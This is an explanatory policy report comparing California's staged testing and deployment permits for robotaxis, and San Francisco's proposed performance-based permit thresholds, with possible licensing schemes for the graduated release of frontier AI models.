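# Staged robotaxi permits as a model for the graduated release of frontier AI

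## Permits, licenses and the release of AI models

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. In California, a company needs the state's permission to operate one on public roads, and the state grants it in stages. The first stage covers testing with a safety driver behind the wheel (drivered testing), the next covers testing with nobody behind the wheel (driverless testing), and the last covers deployment, which means operation outside a testing program, such as a commercial taxi service. At any stage the state can restrict, suspend or revoke the permission.

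A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers often release these models in stages too, first to a few partners and later to the public, but they generally set the stages themselves. A license based on California's robotaxi permits would give some of those decisions to a public authority.

### What a permit does

A permit allows something that is otherwise prohibited. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, bars manufacturers from deploying an autonomous vehicle on a public road until the department has approved their application. If the department has not answered, the vehicle stays off the road. Writers on AI more often use the word "license", which means the same thing here.

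Under staged permits, a company uses a smaller permission to gather the evidence it needs for a larger one. In California, a company has to drive a set number of miles under a testing permit before it can get a deployment permit. Its application must include data from that testing, such as collisions and times when a car stopped in traffic and could not continue. The application must also describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A gate is a decision point that determines whether a company may move to the next stage. A company passes a procedural gate by completing set steps, such as driving a number of test miles or filing a document, and a performance-based gate by meeting a target for measured safety.

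The permission is also limited to an operational design domain, which is the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather for which the manufacturer designed the vehicle and the DMV approved it. The manufacturer must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. To add a road type or a new area, change the hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, it must apply again and wait for approval. The list of changes that need fresh approval does not include a new version of the driving software as such. This omission matters for any comparison with AI, because AI developers usually want to release a new version.

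Finally, a deployment permit has no expiry date but lasts only until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Until April 2026, suspension and revocation were the DMV's only formal penalties, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules added operational restrictions, which narrow what a permit allows without suspending it. The DMV can now cut a company's fleet, shrink its area or hours, or require a test driver in the car again. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from California's freeways while the cars kept working on surface streets, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The burden of proof stays with the company after approval, because to get a restriction lifted it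 must submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV decides whether the data are good enough.

A license can cover a company or a product. A developer license would allow a company to build or offer frontier models at all, and a release license would cover the release of one model. California has something like both for robotaxis. A robotaxi company needs a general manufacturer's license and a deployment permit that specifies the vehicle models and the operational design domain. If the DMV suspends the general license, it may immediately suspend the deployment permit too.

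### Registration, self-certification and liability

American vehicle law uses several tools that are lighter than permits. One is registration, through which an authority learns who is doing what. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, requires most vehicle makers to submit their identity and a description of their products no later than 30 days after manufacturing begins (NHTSA, *New Manufacturers Handbook*, 2025). Because the deadline falls after production has started, this requirement cannot keep a company from starting production.

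Under self-certification, the manufacturer judges whether a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA writes those standards but does not approve designs before sale, as an authority would under type approval, so a car can reach its buyer before anyone in government has examined it. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" when certifying a vehicle, and NHTSA can seek civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation.

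Liability comes later still, when a court orders a company to pay for harm that has already happened. The prospect of paying may make a company careful in advance, but liability does not require it to get approval before it begins, and an award of damages alone does not make it stop. Liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay, and California requires applicants for a deployment permit to show that they can pay, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance.

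California's permit contains all of these tools. The applicant certifies that it has met its duty to register with NHTSA, proves that it can pay damages, and signs many other certifications, including one that its own tests have satisfied it that the vehicles are safe. The permit adds an outside judgment by the DMV, which may ask for more information or consult independent experts about the safety case, and which approves an application only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. However, the DMV mostly reviews the company's own account of the vehicles rather than testing them, so a permit provides less assurance than government testing would.

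### Who regulates a robotaxi in California

Three agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The DMV issues testing and deployment permits and is responsible for driving safety. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. NHTSA sets national vehicle standards and oversees recalls. *Reining in the Risks of Robotaxis*, a Governing article by RAND researchers Park and Villalobos, describes the result as ambiguity over who has authority to regulate what, since a robotaxi is both a vehicle and a service.

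A company that wants to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles needs permits from two state agencies, and it must hold the matching DMV permit before it applies to the CPUC. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists pilot programs, in which companies carry passengers in test vehicles and may not charge them, and deployment programs, in which they may collect fares. Companies that want to carry passengers without a driver must also submit a passenger safety plan. If the DMV takes a company's cars off the road, the company cannot sell driverless rides, even with a CPUC permit. California cities have no comparable permit. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, a guide from an association of city transportation agencies, lists California among the places where a state permitting process supersedes local authority to lead such permitting.

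There is no federal permit to withdraw. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before manufacture, but it may order or encourage a recall of products that violate its standards (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A recall requires the maker to fix a fault, which for a robotaxi can mean new software. Many of the standards predate driverless cars. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reported that in the autumn of 2026 NHTSA was still proposing to drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles driven only by software.

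California's rules tie the state permit to this federal system. Manufacturers must send the DMV a copy of any federal defect report the day they file it, and the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open recall. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, after the same fault led more of its cars into a closed construction zone, the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways.

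### How developers release a model

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. Whether a developer can reverse a release depends mostly on who has a copy of that file.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways to release a model into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Four situations cover most of what matters for licensing.

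During internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The developer can switch it off at any time, but outsiders may not know that the model exists, and a license that took effect only at release would not cover it.

Next, a developer may give access to selected partners, who form an access tier, a class of users who get a model, or some of its capabilities, under set conditions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of selected deployers who access the model through a hosted interface, because the developer can then easily update or shut down every instance. Starting slowly also gives more time to find weaknesses, which may do less harm if they are found early.

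A public product widens access to anyone who signs up, through either a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with naming this approach "structured access", in which the developer provides capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can still technically shut down a public service, although doing so disrupts far more people than ending a partner trial.

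A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and run. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people use "open source" both for models whose code, weights and training data are all public and for models with public weights but other parts withheld. The difference affects what outsiders can learn from a model, but not whether the developer can reverse the release. In both cases, the developer can take down its download page and ask people to stop using the model, but it does not control the machines that hold the copies. For this reason, staged schemes tend to put the weights last. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then offering an interface, and releasing weights only when developers understand the model's safety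 better.

Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. Ending access stops further use, but it does not undo a fraud that someone has already committed with the model's help. Taking a robotaxi fleet off the road likewise does nothing for the people its cars have already hit.

Under California's rules, a manufacturer keeps some control over a self-driving car after selling it, so the sale is more like hosting a model than publishing its weights. The manufacturer must explain to buyers that use of the vehicle depends on the manufacturer holding a valid permit. It also may not let the driving system of a privately owned car operate on public roads until the car has the latest released updates.

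### Could a license do the same for AI models?

Robotaxi permits let public exposure grow as evidence grows. In California, a company needs the state's approval to move to the next stage, and the state can withdraw permission or send the company back to an earlier stage. Developers who release an AI model in stages also expand access as evidence grows, but they do so voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that the best-known release schemes are decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulating bodies run the tiers instead. Whether a license for frontier models could work like California's permits depends on six points.

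1. The kind of gate. A regulator can count test miles and collisions. For a model, someone would have to decide which steps a developer must complete or which measured result it must reach, and whether either says much about the harm to be prevented.
2. Growth of exposure. Robotaxi companies can add cars, districts and road types a few at a time. A model can gain users, new kinds of users or new powers to act on its own, and a trial with careful partners may or may not reveal what a careless or hostile public will do with it.
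3. Partial restrictions. The DMV could close the freeways to Waymo and leave it the surface streets. A regulator of AI would need some equivalent part of a model's service, perhaps one capability or one access tier, that it could close while the rest kept running.
4. Candor. Because regulators work largely from what companies tell them, a license might need a duty of candor, an obligation to tell the regulator all that matters about safety and not only to avoid false statements. The difficulty is how a regulator would find out that a developer had left something out.
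5. Timing. The DMV has 30 business days just to tell an applicant whether its application is incomplete. A review of a frontier model has to be long enough to find something and short enough that the model is still worth releasing at the end of it.
6. Jurisdiction. A robotaxi in San Francisco is on a Californian road, within reach of Californian officials. A developer can run a model on servers in one country for users in another, and anyone with a copy of open weights can run them anywhere with enough computing power, so it matters which authority can issue an order and who would have to obey it.

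## California's permit sequence and its 2026 rules

The legal authority for the three stages comes from section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, which the legislature added in 2012. The section gave the DMV until January 1, 2015 to adopt rules on insurance and on applications to operate autonomous vehicles. According to LegalFix's *Section 38750*, those rules must include any "testing, equipment, and performance standards" that the department concludes are necessary for safe operation, with or without a driver. So the DMV already has the authority to require a measured safety result from companies if it decides one is necessary for safety.

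The first rules, which Autoblog (2014) reprinted, covered only testing. In 2018 the California DMV added permits for driverless testing and for deployment. The rules of April 28, 2026 kept this sequence but set a minimum number of test miles between stages, required a safety case at every stage, and opened the sequence to heavy trucks. The 2026 rules took about a year to adopt. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates the first comment period to April 2025 and lists two more, the last of which closed in February 2026.

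A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to run a robotaxi service on the surface streets of Oakland using ordinary passenger cars.

### Drivered testing

Before Alder can test on a public road, the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, each operational design domain in which it plans to drive. Alder itself decides whether the results show that road testing would be safe.

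Alder then applies for a drivered testing permit. The $3,600 fee covers up to ten cars and twenty test drivers, and Alder must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It also submits documents to the DMV listing every car's model, identification number, license plate and software version. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign them under penalty of perjury.

The test drivers have to qualify too. Each must have held a valid license for three years with almost no traffic violations, must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, and must have no convictions for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. Alder has to train them in defensive driving and in the limits of its system. At this stage the driver is the main protection for other people on the road, so the DMV checks the driver's record as well as the company's plans.

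Alder must also describe its safety case before the first test car goes out. The DMV lists fourteen elements to cover, including system design, testing methods, maintenance and incident response. Four apply only to the later stages: the operational design domain, remote operations, interactions with first responders and misuse by passengers.

The DMV has ten business days to tell Alder whether all the documents have arrived. It then reviews their substance, and the rules set no deadline for that review. A permit lasts two years, after which Alder must apply to renew it.

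During testing, Alder may carry members of the public but may not accept payment for the ride from them or anyone else. It sends the DMV monthly reports on miles driven, system failures and hard braking. Under the rules, braking is hard if the car slows at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour), on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

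These reports replace an older measure. The California DMV's release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* explains that companies had filed annual reports of "disengagements" since 2014. A disengagement occurred when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. A cautious company that told its drivers to take over early would report more disengagements than a careless one. The DMV dropped the measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a driver's intervention only when a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, but each company decides which interventions followed a malfunction.

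### Driverless testing

Alder must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode under its drivered permit before it can apply to remove the driver. Those miles must be on public roads throughout the domain it wants to use. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in 50 days. Companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, so the minimum is about 0.5% of that total.

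Fifty thousand miles is enough to show whether the cars often stall, brake for no reason or misread a common type of intersection. It reveals very little about deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare that both a good system and a fairly bad one would probably get through 50,000 miles without one. The minimum is a procedural requirement, and meeting it shows that Alder has some experience of the streets it wants to use.

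The application includes the results of that driving, with collision reports from the past year and an account of what caused each system failure. Alder must also certify that its cars qualify as Level 4 or Level 5 on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, a person must supervise the car constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver inside its operational design domain, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

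Several of the other requirements cover tasks a driver would have done. Alder must maintain and continuously monitor a communication link to each car, with a backup network. Since July 2026, companies applying for this permit have had to certify that staff who know what the car is doing will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials tell Alder to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Alder must also give police and firefighters a plan that explains how to approach a car, disconnect its power and move it off the road.

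Alder must notify Oakland in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of cars, and send the DMV a copy. It does not need the city's consent.

If the DMV approves, Alder receives a second two-year permit, for driverless testing. This permit is valid only while Alder also holds the drivered permit. Alder still cannot charge passengers.

### The deployment application

Before a car with no driver can be deployed, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 autonomous miles under the driverless testing permit. Alder has therefore driven at least 100,000 miles by the time it applies for deployment, including 50,000 with nobody behind the wheel.

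The company submits its mileage and a year of reports on collisions, hard braking and stranded cars. It certifies that every car has a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and must keep that data for three years. It also certifies that the driving system obeys traffic law, except where breaking a rule would make people safer.

The safety case carries most of the argument. Alder must describe evidence in five areas:

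- Functional safety concerns the danger from parts that break, such as a failed brake controller.
- Safety of the intended function concerns the danger when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a working camera system mistakes a plastic bag for a solid object.
- Artificial intelligence safety concerns risks particular to machine learning.
- Cybersecurity concerns attacks on the car and on the systems that support it.
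- Operational safety concerns how the company runs the fleet, including maintenance and remote staff.

The California DMV asks each company to name the standards and methods it used in these areas rather than prescribing any, because it acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. Its draft capitalized "AI safety", but the DMV later removed the capitals because the phrase did not refer to a specific standard. This approach lets a company use the methods that suit its system, but it makes two companies' safety cases hard to compare.

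The DMV also receives only a "comprehensive description" of how Alder's evidence supports its claims, rather than the whole safety case, because the department thought the full evidence might be too technical and voluminous to require. Some commenters objected that the safety-case requirement went beyond industry definitions, and that outside experts the DMV may consult would see confidential material. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the DMV rejected the first objection and answered the second by promising confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts.

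Whoever completes a plan or report for the application must sign it under penalty of perjury, certifying that its contents are correct. This puts that person at legal risk as well as the company. Misrepresenting safety information is also a ground for immediately suspending the permit.

### Review and the approval standard

The DMV has 30 business days from receipt to notify Alder if its application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the department has another 30 business days to issue a notice of correction if any of the contents are deficient. Together, the two steps can take about twelve weeks, not counting the time Alder takes to respond. An application found incomplete or deficient expires if the DMV has not approved it within a year of its first submission.

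The California DMV's rules set no overall deadline for a final decision on a permit, although they refer to time limits in the Vehicle Code. For driverless cars, the DMV must publish a notice and wait 30 days before approving a permit.

To be approved under section 228.10, Alder must have submitted everything the rules require and done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that operation of its driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury."

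The section sets no crash-rate limit. The rules do not define "unreasonable" or specify a benchmark, so they leave open whether Alder's cars must be safer than an average human driver, a careful one, or other companies' robotaxis. The DMV sees the collision reports, but no set number of collisions automatically leads to a refusal.

California's gate therefore has a procedural part, which requires miles and documents, and a part that depends on the DMV's judgment. Neither part is performance-based, because Alder does not have to reach any fixed result. The DMV must approve an application that meets the standard, but it also decides whether the standard is met, and Inside Global Tech describes its discretion as substantial.

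Discretion has practical advantages. Fifty thousand driverless miles are too few to prove a low rate of serious injury, and a threshold based on minor collisions could reward a company for avoiding difficult streets. An official can also consider a single alarming incident that barely changes the average. But Alder cannot know in advance what will be enough, and people in Oakland have no published figure to check the decision against.

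If the DMV refuses, Alder has 60 days to request a hearing. The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints a DMV officer or employee to conduct it. Alder receives a decision within 30 days after the hearing ends.

### Changes that need new approval

Suppose the DMV approves Alder for Oakland's surface streets at up to 35 miles per hour, from six in the morning until midnight, except in heavy rain. Permits can be much broader. One listed in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* in 2025 covered all or part of 26 cities around Los Angeles, at all hours and speeds, including in rain and fog.

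Under section 228.12, Alder must apply for an amended deployment permit if it wants to:

1. operate at a different level of automation;
2. drive on a different type of road;
3. raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
4. operate in a different geographic area;
5. remove a restricted condition, such as the exclusion of heavy rain;
6. add a different make or model of vehicle; or
7. change its days or hours of operation.

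Each application costs $3,275 and needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more autonomous miles of testing throughout the intended domain. The California DMV makes no exception for small changes, so as the rule is worded, Alder would have to test for the same 25,000 miles to run an hour later as to drive on freeways at 65 miles per hour.

Alder must complete all three stages in order the first time, but when it expands its service, it can skip the middle stage, driverless testing, if the DMV finds the evidence sufficient. It may drive the 25,000 miles for an expansion under either of its testing permits, so it could test on the freeway with a driver behind the wheel and then apply to offer driverless freeway rides.

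The list also leaves out fleet size. Alder describes its expected fleet in its safety case, but going from 50 cars to 2,000 is not one of the seven changes, as long as the cars are an approved model and stay within the approved domain. During testing, however, Alder must add each new car to its permit. The DMV can order a company to cut its fleet if a problem appears, but this kind of growth does not need the DMV's prior approval. A larger fleet exposes more people to any faults in the cars, even if each car is as safe as before.

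New driving software is also missing from the list, but the DMV can immediately suspend the permit of a company that deploys autonomous functions it did not disclose in its application. An update that improves how the car handles a left turn would probably not count as a new function. It could still introduce a new fault, which the DMV would learn about from reports or complaints after the update was on the road.

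### Reports after deployment

Once Alder is in commercial service, it reports mileage, system failures and cars that block traffic to the DMV every quarter instead of every month, and it no longer files routine reports of hard braking for the deployed fleet. It files collision reports on the federal timetable, and the DMV can demand more information about any collision, including video and the commands the software gave to the brakes and steering.

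The DMV also gets information from the police. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. Alder must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The rule on these notices sets no fine, so their effect depends on what the DMV does with the information.

The DMV can also send Alder a formal request for information about an incident, and may base an initial inquiry on a credible report from the public. It can ask which software version the car was running and whether similar incidents have occurred. Alder must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. A company that ignores such a request risks suspension of its permit.

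### Heavier vehicles

Until April 2026, California banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the end of that ban. Heavy trucks go through the same three stages but need ten times as many miles, while vehicles that travel no faster than 25 miles per hour need far fewer.

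| Permission sought | Ordinary light vehicle | Low-speed vehicle | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless testing permit | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 10,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| First driverless deployment permit | 50,000 miles without a driver | 10,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver and 500,000 without |
| Change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 miles with a test driver | 10,000 miles with a test driver | 250,000 miles with a test driver |
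| Change to a deployment permit | 25,000 miles under either testing permit | 10,000 miles under either testing permit | 250,000 miles under either testing permit |

A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of a stage's 500,000 required miles in other states if it gives California the same reports on that testing. At least 100,000 must be driven in California, within the domain where the company intends to operate. For Alder, only miles driven under its California permits count toward its minimum.

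The California DMV also bars driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as warehouses, terminals and fueling stations. The program excludes trucks that carry oversize loads or bulk liquids, as well as household movers' vehicles. The department thus used vehicle weight and cargo type to decide how much evidence to require and which uses to exclude.

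Driverless heavy trucks were politically contentious before the rules existed. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept them off the state's roads (Mishra, Reuters, 2026). In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, sued over the new heavy-truck rules.

### Permits to carry passengers

Alder also needs the CPUC's permission to run a taxi service. The CPUC has an unpaid pilot program and a paid deployment program, each available with or without a driver.

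Alder could join these programs as it moves through the DMV's stages. While it tests with a driver, a drivered pilot permit would let it offer free rides to the public. A driverless testing permit from the DMV would let it apply for the driverless pilot, which requires a passenger safety plan. The plan matters because drivers also help passengers who fall ill, get into the wrong car or feel threatened by another rider, and without a driver someone else has to.

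Alder cannot charge for rides in test vehicles, so it pays for at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can earn any money from driverless rides. This gives Alder a reason to move quickly, and also makes the final permit valuable enough that the company should fear losing it.

Few companies had reached that point before the new rules. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* reported 31 DMV permit holders for drivered testing, six for driverless testing (Apollo, AutoX, Nuro, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox) and three for deployment. Some companies may never have applied for the next stage, so the drop from 31 to three does not show that the DMV turned companies away.

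### Tesla's service with human drivers

Tesla carries paying passengers in California without a driverless permit. A person in the driver's seat supervises the car while Tesla's driver-assistance software does much of the driving. Tesla runs the service under a CPUC permit for charter-party carriers, the category that covers chauffeured cars, rather than an autonomous-vehicle permit.

The arrangement works because California defines autonomous vehicles as those at Levels 3, 4 and 5, and the DMV's permits cover only these. If a person must watch the road constantly, the car is at Level 2, and California treats that person as its driver. The ban on fares in test vehicles, the mileage minimum, the safety case and the monthly reports therefore do not apply.

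Tesla can charge for a ride in which software steers while a driver supervises, but a robotaxi company in drivered testing cannot, even though a passenger might notice little difference. The legal distinction depends on what the system can do, or what its maker designed it to do, without supervision.

California's definition of an autonomous car includes cars that a company designs with the goal of reaching Level 3 or above. The California DMV may decide for itself whether a car qualifies, based on demonstrations, reports from other agencies and even media coverage. A company may not advertise a car as autonomous unless the car meets that definition and the manufacturer holds the necessary permit.

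Tesla's supervised trips do not bring it closer to a driverless service under the DMV's rules. The required 50,000 miles must be driven autonomously under a testing permit, so Tesla would have to go through the same stages as Alder to remove its drivers.

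## San Francisco's proposal to tie each stage to measured performance

California's rules specify how many miles Alder must drive before each application, but not how safely it must drive them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) has proposed permits that specify both. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) describes five stages, each with limits on where, when and how widely an operator may run its cars. To reach the next stage, the operator must drive a minimum number of miles and keep its rates of collisions and other incidents below set thresholds.

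The framework has no legal force. SFCTA's board voted for it 9–0 on September 30, 2025, with two members absent, but SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) approves only a report. San Francisco has no role in permitting robotaxi services, as SFCTA acknowledges, so a city body can only try to persuade those who do. SFCTA staff have since worked with legislators and with state and federal regulators to promote performance-based permits, but the DMV did not include such permits in its April 2026 rules.

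### Five stages and their limits

SFCTA sets its fleet limits per 250,000 residents. The table shows them for a city of 850,000, roughly the size of San Francisco.

| Stage | Maximum fleet | Hours | Area | Top speed | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 340 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | No members of the public |
| Driverless pilot | 170 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph | Free rides |
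| Driverless commercial, phase 1 | 340 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph | Paid rides |
| Driverless commercial, phase 2 | 1,700 | Midday and evening | All but the urban core | 35 mph | Paid rides |
| Driverless commercial, phase 3 | 3,400 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | Paid rides |

The limits are loose while a trained driver can take over and much tighter once the driver is gone. An operator that has tested on freeways in all weather still has to start driverless service on slow streets, in the evening and in fair weather. SFCTA chose these conditions because fewer people are on the road at those times and a slower car is less likely to cause serious injury.

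Under California's rules, by contrast, Alder could ask for all of Oakland at all hours in its first driverless application.

### Thresholds for moving up

SFCTA measures collisions, injuries and deaths. It also measures events that may give early warning of poor performance: unexpected stops in a traffic lane, retrievals by staff or a tow truck, obstruction of emergency responders, and disengagements.

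The thresholds for the first group are the 2022 national rates for human drivers: 1.32 collisions with only property damage, 0.75 injuries and 0.0133 deaths per million miles. These stay the same at every stage because SFCTA believes a crash record worse than that of human drivers is never acceptable for robotaxis. Most of the other thresholds get stricter as the service grows. The next table converts them to events per million miles.

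| To enter | Minimum miles to date | Stops over 2 minutes | Stops over 15 minutes | Responders obstructed | Cars retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot | 2 million with a safety driver | 5,000 | 500 | 70 | 70 |
| Commercial phase 1 | 1 million driverless | 1,670 | 170 | 30 | 30 |
| Commercial phase 2 | 2 million driverless | 250 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Commercial phase 3 | 5 million driverless | 125 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

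To leave drivered testing, an operator must also average no more than one disengagement every 200 miles.

SFCTA calls the crash thresholds placeholders. National figures include many roads unlike San Francisco's, and people do not report all their collisions. The agency also suggests that a regulator consider a stricter threshold, such as the crash record of alert and attentive drivers.

An operator that misses a threshold may stay at its current stage on provisional status, drop back a stage or lose its permit. The regulator decides which, taking into account how serious the incident was and who caused it, and must document its reasons even if it takes no action. Three months earlier, in a letter to the DMV titled *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), SFCTA had asked for a stricter rule that would require the department to begin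 enforcement after any breach of a published standard.

### A simulated operator

SFCTA simulated a company called Omicron to show how the process would run. The agency used synthetic data because California's reporting was too incomplete to test the framework on a real operator.

Omicron spends 22 months testing with drivers and then starts a driverless pilot. It has one minor collision early in the pilot. Its driverless cars have covered only about 309,000 miles by the end of that quarter, so its collision rate is 3.24 per million miles. This is well over the limit of 1.32, and the regulator puts Omicron on provisional status. The rate must then fall every quarter. It drops below the limit after about six months, and Omicron moves to paid service once it has enough miles.

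Blocked traffic causes Omicron's longest delay. In the second commercial phase, it could otherwise have advanced as early as October 2025, but its rate of stops over two minutes stays too high until April 2027. By the end of 2032, its cars have driven about 220 million driverless miles, with 140 injuries and no deaths.

The simulation shows that a regulator could operate the process, but it provides no evidence that the thresholds would separate safe systems from unsafe ones. SFCTA based Omicron's simulated crash rates on human crash rates, so the company was always likely to come out near the human benchmark. SFCTA therefore overstates the result when it says the simulation validates the framework's ability to track performance and manage risk.

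### What 50,000 miles can establish

If Alder drives its 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on its injury-crash rate. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile and crashes occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3, so a clean record gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*m*. For 50,000 miles, the limit is 60 injury crashes per million miles.

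The human benchmark in SFCTA's framework is 0.75 injuries per million miles, so Alder's clean record rules out only rates more than about 80 times as high. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts injured people rather than crashes, and city streets may be more dangerous than the national average. Even if the right benchmark for Oakland were five times as high, Alder's record would still rule out only rates more than about 16 times that benchmark.

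A bad system would also have a good chance of passing, so the test would barely distinguish it from one as safe as a human driver. If Alder's cars injured people ten times as often as human drivers do, they would still have a 69% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury, compared with 96% if they matched human drivers.

SFCTA asked the DMV to raise the minimum to at least 1 million miles per stage. If Alder drove that far without an injury, the upper limit on its injury rate would fall to 3 per million miles, which is still four times the human benchmark. Alder would need 4 million miles without an injury to show with the same confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers. To show the same for deaths, it would need about 225 million miles without a death.

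The rule of three also assumes that the cars, the software and the streets stay much the same, so even a long clean record is weaker evidence of safety with a new version of the software or in a district where the cars have never driven.

### Passing a procedural gate with an unsafe system

Alder can plan for procedural permit requirements because it knows how far it must drive and which documents it must file. The DMV can check the mileage and the documents without settling any scientific dispute.

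The mileage requirement is weak because it measures effort rather than performance. SFCTA calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, so a company could complete both testing stages in less than two months, not counting the DMV's review. Commuters together drive more than 50,000 miles on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in one three-hour morning peak. The agency also argued that the draft's wording would let a company name all of California as its domain, drive the length of the state and back 30 times, and qualify to apply for deployment.

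As a second safeguard, the DMV can refuse a company whose cars pose an unreasonable risk. It could presumably see that 30 trips up and down the state are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in downtown San Francisco. But its judgment depends on its evidence and staff, and SFCTA doubted that the department had the capacity to review safety cases, which often run to hundreds of pages. SFCTA suggested that outside reviewers, chosen by the DMV and paid by the company, check them against UL 4600, an industry standard for safety cases.

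SFCTA also wanted a public definition of "unreasonable," perhaps based on an unimpaired, attentive human driver in the same conditions. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), commenting with the city's police and fire departments, wanted robotaxis to meet the standards for professional drivers who carry passengers. SFMTA (2025) warned that safety cases could be ineffective without metrics or thresholds. Counting the average driver in SFCTA's framework, the two agencies suggested three different benchmarks. Choosing between them is partly a decision about how much risk the public should accept, which data cannot settle.

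### What a performance-based gate needs

A performance-based gate can stop a dangerous system that would pass a procedural one. Under SFCTA's framework, a single injury in the first million driverless miles would put an operator over the limit. Cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of driving that far without an injury.

Cars exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 47% chance of passing at the million-mile mark, so the framework would hold back more than half of such operators through bad luck. They could recover by driving further, since one injury in 1.4 million miles is within the limit, but this would lower their injury rate without making the cars any safer. Omicron left provisional status this way, and the simulation does not show that it fixed anything.

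The rates in SFCTA's simulated reports cover all driverless miles to date, so they can miss a sudden decline in a large fleet's safety. At the end of the simulation, Omicron could have injured another 25 people in a single day, perhaps because of a faulty software update, and its rate would still have been below 0.75 per million miles. A regulator would need to look at recent miles separately, or use its discretion, to catch such a decline.

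SFCTA acknowledges the statistical limits. It says its framework is mainly concerned with managing risk, by limiting the public's exposure to danger, and less with proving safety. The early-warning measures matter because they count events that are more frequent than collisions. In the quarter when Omicron has one collision, it has 63 stops of over two minutes, enough to estimate a rate. But a car that often blocks traffic may not often hit people, and the simulation does not test whether the two are correlated.

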